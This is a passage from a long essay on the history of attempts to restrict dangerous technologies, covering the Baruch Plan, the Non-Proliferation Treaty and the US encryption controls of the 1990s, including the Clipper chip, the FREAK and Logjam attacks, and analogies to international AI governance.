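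The weak point was the denatured fuel. The consultants believed that mixing another substance into plutonium or uranium-235 would make it useless for bombs unless somebody built a complex plant to remove it. Zaidi and Dafoe say this isn't technically possible. They are right about plutonium, but engineers can dilute uranium-235 with ordinary uranium. Most nuclear power stations today use such fuel, though a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution.

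The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move, so they wanted the authority to do its own research on explosives. But they thought nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, and the United States did so in a hydrogen bomb six years later. Partly by luck, control of uranium would still have covered the hydrogen bomb, because it needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

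### If a government seized a plant

The authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they stood in. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the major powers, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also give the other powers clear warning, and the consultants estimated that the government responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Making a small number of weapons with fuel diverted from a licensed power reactor would take even longer, perhaps two or three years.

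That warning would have been valuable, but the other powers would mainly have used it to arm themselves, so an arms race would still have been possible. The plan would have left the major powers in roughly the same position, about a year from the bomb, and let each see when another began to build one. A small country with no plant on its soil would have had to rely on friendly powers to arm quickly enough.

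### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the proposed international authority but insisted much more on punishment, with fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the authority's plants. He thought a government that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debates.

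Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, this would probably have had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which countries could make without a United Nations vote. But the proposal gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to object.

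The order of steps mattered more. A survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium, would come first, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans would give up little in the early stages and could walk away once they had learned what the Soviet Union had.

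Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, contrasts Baruch's emphasis on enforcement with the earlier report's reliance on trust, and says the Soviets showed cautious interest in that report. The two plans did differ on punishment, but the consultants had been nearly as careful as Baruch about the order of steps. They too put raw materials first, and they assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, because it would still have its plants. Acheson's committee added that nothing in the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

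### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days after Baruch with a plan that reversed the order. Under the draft convention described in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The Security Council would keep its veto. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko also argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. A telegram published by the US Department of State shows that the American embassy in Moscow thought inspection was the basic issue and that he was trying to hide it.

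Each side asked the other to take the first risk. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first and the Soviet government had cheated, the United States would have faced the Soviet army in Europe without its main deterrent, while it was sending its own troops home. If the Soviet Union had opened its mines and factories first, it would have revealed bombing targets to a hostile power that still had atomic weapons. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk on each side, but neither government seriously tried them.

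There is also good evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A few weeks earlier, one of his delegation's scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The proposal placed control within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

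On 31 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance of taking effect, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. An article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* nevertheless described disagreement over the veto as the only major one left.

The Soviet government made a more detailed offer in June 1947, under which international inspectors would visit plants that governments still owned. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the offer bore "a great similarity" to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas the Soviet Union in 1947 still wanted the Americans to give theirs up.

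### Weak support in Washington

The Americans were less committed to the plan than they appeared. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can win powerful supporters after a shock like Hiroshima, but that the support may be cynical and short-lived. In 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted Soviet concessions in return for atomic information. In July 1945 he demanded that the Soviet Union liberalise, and that September, just before he retired, he proposed a direct agreement with it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his own department. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946.

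Some officials supported negotiations mainly because the public liked them and because the Soviet Union would get the blame if they failed. Baruch himself came to think that America could insist on its own terms. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes him as saying, "After all, we've got it and they haven't." By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

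Secrecy made it harder for officials to judge what they were offering to give up. General Groves based his forecast of a long American monopoly partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed covered 97 per cent of output by December 1945. Few people knew about it, so few could point out that it might fail. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves won arguments by reminding opponents of what they weren't allowed to know, and he almost replaced Lilienthal's consultants with his own advisers.

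This is convincing evidence that secrecy distorted American judgement, but much weaker evidence that openness would have produced a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes, and they warn against concluding much from the outcome of a single case.

### Who would have controlled the authority?

The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee the authority much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and left the details to whoever wrote its charter. Those details would have determined who held power. Unless the permanent members could protect themselves with a veto, the majority would have ruled, and in 1946 the United States could count on most of the votes. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky called the scheme an international trust under American domination, and the vote of ten to none suggests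 that he was at least partly right. That majority might not have lasted, though, because dozens of former colonies later joined the United Nations and often voted against the United States.

Some people wanted to go further than an atomic agency and create a world government. Albert Einstein, writing in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found one and entrust the bomb to it. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. Four Soviet scientists replied in 1947 that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies.

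George Orwell worried about the absence of such a government. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, he argued that expensive, difficult-to-make weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He expected two or three monstrous super-states, each unconquerable and ruled by an oligarchy. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are Orwell's cheap weapons made too powerful. Together, the two writers describe most of the trade-off between restricting powerful weapons and letting them spread.

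The danger of domination came more from whoever would enforce the plan than from the international authority itself. The authority would have had no army, its plants would have been at the mercy of their host countries, and the consultants wanted to leave as much work as possible in national hands. But someone had to carry out the swift punishments Baruch wanted, and in the late 1940s that could only have been the United States, which had the bombers and the atomic bombs.

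### Peaceful technology in exchange for inspection

In December 1953, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would receive nuclear technology for peaceful use and promise not to turn it into weapons. The Soviet government was sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly to stop the Americans from dominating the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It supported India and other developing countries in opposing strict safeguards.

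The result was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946. It regulates and inspects the nuclear industry but does not own it. By then, geologists had found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer realistic.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain:

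- States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.
- All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.
- Every member may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help others to do so should.
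- All members, including the five, must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- A member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

A government declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. They try to detect a missing "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium, as set by the IAEA) early enough for other governments to react.

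Inspection under the treaty had problems that the consultants of 1946 would have recognised. Iraq had joined the treaty but ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors were checking the material Iraq had declared, and they didn't find the secret work until after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have accepted it.

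Iran shows that even effective inspection may not establish what a government intends. Inspectors found that by June 2025 the country had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, so other governments had to argue about the purpose of Iran's programme. Under the 1946 plan, an Iranian enrichment plant would itself have been a violation.

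### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year to agree on common rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their 1978 guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992 they required most customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, which in effect extended the treaty's main condition to countries outside it. In 2008, largely at American urging, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the rules, allowing it to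 trade without giving up its weapons.

Supply controls also failed to prevent theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the mid-1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs belonged to a joint enterprise of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which suggests that international ownership does not by itself keep knowledge secure.

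### Has it worked?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

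The spread of nuclear weapons certainly slowed. Six countries got the bomb between 1945 and 1967, or about one every four years, counting Israel, which is commonly thought to have been the sixth. Only four more, including South Africa, have got it in the 58 years since the treaty opened for signature, or about one every 14 years. Of those four, only North Korea had earlier promised under the treaty not to.

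But Kennedy was warning about what might happen if nobody acted, so his number is a poor baseline. The countries most eager and able to build a bomb had probably done so first. Many others had reasons to abstain that had little to do with the treaty. For example, West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

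Treaty membership is also a misleading guide to the treaty's effect, because governments that don't want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for how inclined each state was to join, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, although no such adjustment can capture everything a government privately wants.

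Sharing peaceful technology may have undone some of the benefit. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Four-fifths of the countries that began a programme had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which began before such help was available.

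The four-fifths figure is less damning than it sounds, because many countries received civilian help and most never sought a bomb. A government that secretly wants one also has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so wanting a bomb may sometimes have led to the civilian agreement. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, also from 2009, found that sensitive help, such as bomb designs or enrichment and reprocessing plants, predicted success in getting a bomb, but ordinary civilian assistance did not. In a 2017 article, Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that such a programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

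The evidence suggests that training and power reactors add a modest risk of proliferation, while enrichment and reprocessing plants add a serious one. The consultants made a similar distinction in 1946.

Miller also studied sanctions, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He used data on proliferation around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, they have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start one.

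The two findings are consistent. In a hypothetical case, ten governments would like a bomb, and the threat of US sanctions persuades seven not to try. The other three care least about sanctions, and none of them gives in when the United States imposes them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of zero, although the policy prevented seven programmes out of ten. This is why a list of famous failures like North Korea is poor evidence about deterrence.

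Only about ten countries have ever built the bomb, so in all these studies, coding a few cases differently can change the result. In 2016, Mark Bell tested the usual explanations together and found that most did little to predict which countries would proliferate. The treaty, American alliances and the threat of sanctions together probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would have been, but nobody can say with confidence how much of that the treaty achieved by itself.

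### What it cost

The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts nuclear weapons only in countries that had built and exploded one before 1967. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, giving up the chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Its defenders can reply that a country without the bomb gains a good deal when its neighbours don't have one either. That benefit explains why so many countries joined, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair.

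The five nuclear-weapon states have done much less to disarm than they promised. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that they must negotiate on disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. World stockpiles kept growing for almost two decades after the 1968 treaty, to about 70,000 warheads, and have since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

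The treaty also recognised nuclear powers regardless of how they governed themselves or treated other countries. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia, among others, would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, and used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent. Still, Russia's behaviour is a clear example of a permitted holder using a restricted weapon to intimidate a country without one.

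Governments have also gone to war to stop others from getting the bomb:

| Year | Attack | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor | Research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that Iraq then began a more determined secret programme |
| 2003 | The United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly over an alleged nuclear programme | The IAEA had found no sign of a revived programme, and there was none |
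| 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who lost track of its enriched uranium |

The invasion of Iraq and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians. A full account of the harms of non-proliferation has to include the war, though it would be unfair to blame the treaty for it, since the Security Council never authorised the invasion.

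### The nuclear analogy for AI

People who want international control of AI have borrowed from every stage of this history. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" resembles the later bargain. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries outside the group. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine something closer to the raid on Osirak, in which rival powers deter one another from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI systems of any state that tries.

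The dispute is partly about whether a bargain like the one in 1968 is possible yet. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the superpowers could agree in 1968 because each could already destroy the other. On this view, a country that leads in AI should not expect its rivals to accept rules that keep it ahead.

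Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the wait could be long. Once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more bombs add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. They see no similar point for AI, because a better system might always be worth having. They also note that everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while there may be no such vivid example of AI's dangers before governments have to decide.

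Dual use, which made simple inspection unworkable in 1946, is at least as serious a problem for AI, since chips also have both civilian and military uses. The consultants' solution was to propose that only the international authority could carry out certain physical activities, such as mining uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is a very large training run. But a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit based on size would need constant revision, and the people revising it would have to know as much about AI as the leading laboratories do. The consultants wanted their authority to be the best-informed body in its field for the same reason. No international organisation knows that much about AI today, so the proposed AI treaties would have to create one that does or rely on the companies they are meant to restrain.

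## Export controls and government access: the dispute over encryption

Inspectors can check whether plutonium is missing from a plant, but encryption is mathematics and software, which anyone can copy without removing the original. The United States therefore tried to control it in other ways. Around 1980, officials asked academics to submit cryptography papers for review before publication. Through the 1990s they required licences to export encryption software, at first under the same rules as weapons, and in 1993 they proposed an encryption chip whose keys the government would hold. By 2000 they had abandoned most of these measures.

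### What public-key encryption does

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people must exchange the key safely before they can write to each other. *Public-key encryption* removes this step by giving each person two keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keep the other secret to decrypt it. A bank can give its public key to millions of strangers, and none of them can use it to read the others' messages.

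Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the first such method in 1976. It lets two people agree on a secret while others listen. Suppose that Alice and Bob openly choose the prime number 23 and the base 5. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, follows the same steps and sends Alice 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power of 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power of 15. When they divide their results by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the private numbers 6 and 15. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the best known attack is to work out one of the private numbers, a "discrete logarithm" problem that is easy when the prime is 23 and extremely hard when it is hundreds of digits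 long.

British codebreakers had found public-key methods a few years earlier, and their government kept the discovery secret until 1997. The secrecy made little difference, because the Americans developed the same idea independently.

Encryption works equally well against every eavesdropper. Textbooks call the eavesdropper Eve and assume she is malicious, but *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) notes that the government wanted people to consider a case in which Eve is a police officer with a warrant. A dissident hiding from the secret police and a drug dealer hiding from detectives can use the same program. The Clinton administration acknowledged in the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) that the technology that protects business secrets and privacy also helps terrorists and drug dealers.

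### Asking academics to submit their papers

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography, to warn that the speakers might be breaking the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The agency's director later said that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have the support of their universities' lawyers.

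The following spring, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret. He risked two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, officials withdrew both orders within the year.

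The NSA mainly feared that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, notice that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that helped them attack American ones. It expected its equipment to last for decades, and in 1982 it was designing codes for use until 2030. But American banks needed good encryption too. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) records that they were by then moving about $400 billion a day by computer. Wallerstein accepted that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving businesses open to sabotage.

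A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It proposed that authors send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

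Accounts differ on whether the review scheme worked. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein says that everyone was satisfied with how those cases ended. Pierce calls the scheme a failure and quotes a book that describes researchers as all but ignoring it. The number of papers reviewed is better evidence, and it suggests that researchers did not ignore the scheme, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. However, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending the agency all its papers on cryptography, so the total may reflect the practice of a few institutions more than a willingness to cooperate across the field.

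The agency worried most that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The two biggest papers of the period, Diffie and Hellman's and the one that introduced the RSA system, had been published before the review began.

### Encryption as a munition

The United States Munitions List, which sets out the military goods that need an export licence, covered scramblers and encryption devices. It also covered unclassified "technical data" about them, a term so broad that a court thought it could include the principles of the diesel engine, because armies use trucks. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that applying these rules to private scientists' ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the advice wasn't binding and the rules stayed in force.

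Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. But a company needed the State Department's permission to sell the same encryption abroad, and so did anyone who offered a free encryption program for download. Blaze recalls that the message to industry was that encryption the government couldn't break would not get a licence.

Officials readily licensed weak encryption. For ordinary ciphers the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search for a 128-bit key would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long. For the public-key part of a connection, the limit was 512 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a strong version for Americans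 and a weak one for everyone else.

The limits rested on the assumption that the NSA would have enough computing power to break exported products but thieves would not. Computers got cheaper every year, so thieves would eventually have enough too.

### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The government worried that criminals would buy it, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the NSA's design and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the plan as voluntary, and under an accompanying directive the attorney general was to pay for encryption devices with confiscated assets.

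The approach was called *key escrow*, because somebody else would keep a copy of each key in case the police needed it. With the Clipper chip, it had five steps:

1. The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a secret "unit key". Two government agencies each stored one share of that key. The shares looked random, and only someone with both could rebuild the key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key, which the chips used to encrypt the conversation.
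3. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key, then added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypted this 128-bit package with a "family key" common to all the chips and sent it along with the call. Engineers called the package the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
4. The receiving chip checked the LEAF and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
5. Police with a warrant would record the call, open the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. The two agencies would then release their shares of the unit key, which unlocked the session key and so the conversation.

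This was a practical version of Bostrom's later suggestion that his surveillance system require the consent of several independent parties. Clipper's safeguard was weak because both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so a president could have pressured both.

### The flaw Matt Blaze found

Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's own laboratories. The NSA lent him samples of a related device, a computer card, and agreed to let him publish what he learned. He wanted to know what stopped someone from using the strong cipher while sending a useless LEAF.

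Very little stopped a user from sending a fake copy of the session key. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify that the encrypted copy was genuine. It could only check the 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other details of the call. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A user could try random strings on his own chip until it accepted one, then send that string with his message. The recipient's chip would accept it too, but police who decrypted it would find nonsense where the key should be.

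NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that escrow had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. This was partly right. Searching for a fake LEAF took too long to be convenient at the start of a phone call, and a criminal had easier ways to avoid a wiretap, such as buying a different product. But that second point hurt the case for Clipper more than the flaw did, because if criminals could choose another product, a voluntary system would mostly give the police access to people who had nothing to hide. The FBI seems to have understood this, since documents described in EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* show that it believed this type of encryption would have to be compulsory.

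Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. The database of keys would have been a valuable target for spies. The chip also made encryption expensive when software was making it almost free, and customers had to trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. AT&T was the only company that released a full product.

### Why the government gave up

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which let anyone with a home computer use public-key encryption. Somebody put it on the internet, and people around the world were soon using it, which showed how little export licensing could do once a program was freely available. In 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's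 entire source code as a book. The rules treated printed code more leniently than code on a disk, although someone abroad could scan the printed code back into electronic form.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is a language in which programmers express ideas. Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in 1996 that code is speech and ruled that the licensing system was a prior restraint on it. In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her later ruling on the revised rules by two votes to one. The panel objected, much as Pierce had 15 years earlier, that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate access to a court.

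The case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but no court settled how much danger would justify restricting it. The Supreme Court never ruled on that question or on the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*.

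In July 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress for access to encryption keys. Industry representatives answered that restrictions would only boost sales by foreign firms, according to *Computer Coding Could Cripple Cops, FBI Warns* (Pressman, 1997). Two years later, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American controls could not keep encryption from foreign buyers, who had many other suppliers, a condition that export law calls *foreign availability*.

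The government moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996. In January 2000 the department loosened its rules for mass-market and open-source software, according to the timeline in Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attribute the change to both court rulings and executive action. Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts, because the new rules also eased exports of finished retail products, while Bernstein's case concerned only source code.

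While they lasted, the controls kept strong encryption out of the standard products that most people used, though anyone who went looking for PGP could still get it. They therefore worked best against people who made no effort to hide anything. This may have helped the NSA gather foreign intelligence, but how much it helped is still secret.

### Did encryption cripple the police?

In March 1995, FBI Director Louis Freeh warned a House subcommittee that if the police lost the ability to wiretap, they would be "unable to recover" (EPIC's *Excerpts from Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Louis Freeh*). In 1997 he said that strong encryption without access for the police "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He had some examples by February 2000, when he reported 53 cases from the previous year in which the FBI had been unable to read encrypted files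 (The Register, 2000).

American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps in criminal cases, which give a partial test:

| Period | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 (0.5%) | 15 (0.05%) |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 (23%) |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 (28%) |

The first row comes from the Mercatus Center's *Going Dark?* (2016), which concluded that encryption was an insignificant obstacle. Blaze thought so too in 2011. Both were right about the years they looked at, but the conclusion is out of date. According to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, police failed to read encrypted messages in more than a quarter of authorised wiretaps. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 of those wiretaps. Without those 329, the share is about 35 per cent.

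The early figures may also have been too low. Amy Hess, an FBI official, objected in 2015 that agents don't pursue a wiretap if they expect the target to use encryption (The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015)). Wiretaps have since fallen by 58 per cent, from 4,148 in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025, as one would expect if she were right. But the fall had other causes too. For example, the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog in 2024, and government shutdowns delayed some work in 2025.

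The officials were right that encryption would eventually block many wiretaps, though it took far longer than they implied. But they were wrong about the consequences. Violent crime in the United States fell by roughly half in the 25 years after 1993. Encryption didn't cause that fall, but it would be unlikely if police had lost the ability to fight crime. Arrests from wiretap investigations rose slightly in 2025, to 5,633. Investigations can also succeed when police can't read messages, because they can still learn who called whom, search a phone or recruit an informer.

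Blaze wrote in 2011 that investigators had already adapted their methods to encryption. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the sender and recipient both have to be able to read it, and their devices usually have weaknesses. The FBI later went further and secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, ANOM, which criminals paid to use. Police around the world arrested more than 800 people when the operation ended in 2021. Blaze also wrote that encryption is very good at stopping mass interception of messages but much less good at stopping the police from targeting one suspect. That is close to ideal for anyone worried about authoritarian control, at least where courts decide who the suspects are.

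Governments have kept seeking access to encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case after paying an outside firm to open it. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from Britain rather than obey an order for access. Many companies now deliberately avoid holding their users' encryption keys, so they cannot hand them over.

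Opponents of key escrow had predicted that access built for the police would attract spies. Clipper never had enough users to test this prediction, but in 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, which the FBI had warned about for thirty years. The break-in is strong evidence that the danger was real, although a better-guarded system might have kept the hackers out.

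The industry's forecast is harder to assess. American firms went on to dominate the world's software market, so the controls evidently did them no lasting damage, but that may be only because the controls ended in time.

### The weak keys that outlived the rules

The relaxation of export controls in 2000 made the weak export keys unnecessary, but web servers kept supporting them so that old browsers would still work. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested the weak keys.

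On 3 March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which showed that export-grade encryption was still a danger. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as the wireless connection in a café, could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of bugs, many browsers accepted this key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust supported export-grade encryption. Among the million most popular domain names, the share was 9.6 per cent. The NSA's website was among those affected.

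Logjam, which followed in May, did the same to Diffie and Hellman's method. It relied on a flaw in the protocol, since the server's signature didn't show which strength of encryption the server had chosen. Most of the work in solving a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime number, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against every site that shares the prime. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the top million were vulnerable, and that 92 per cent of these used one of just two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculation for each prime, they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

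A third attack on leftovers from the 1990s, which *DROWN* described in 2016, threatened 33 per cent of all secure web servers.

These percentages measure how many sites were exposed, and nobody knows how many people were attacked. An attack could succeed only if the visitor's browser was also vulnerable and the attacker was in the right place. Programmers share the blame, because they wrote the bugs and kept the weak options for 15 years after they could have removed them, but the weak options existed only because of the export rules. Repairs were quick once the danger was public, and the share of exposed sites soon fell from 36.7 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Replacing the algorithms affected by the weaknesses that AI companies found in December 2026 may be a much bigger job than switching off an obsolete option.

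### Lessons for technologies that could kill millions

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption dispute as a reason not to reach automatically for extraordinary restrictions on AI. On feasibility the comparison is fair, because a licence could no more recall published model weights than it could recall PGP. (It is less apt for advanced chips, which the United States now puts under export control.)

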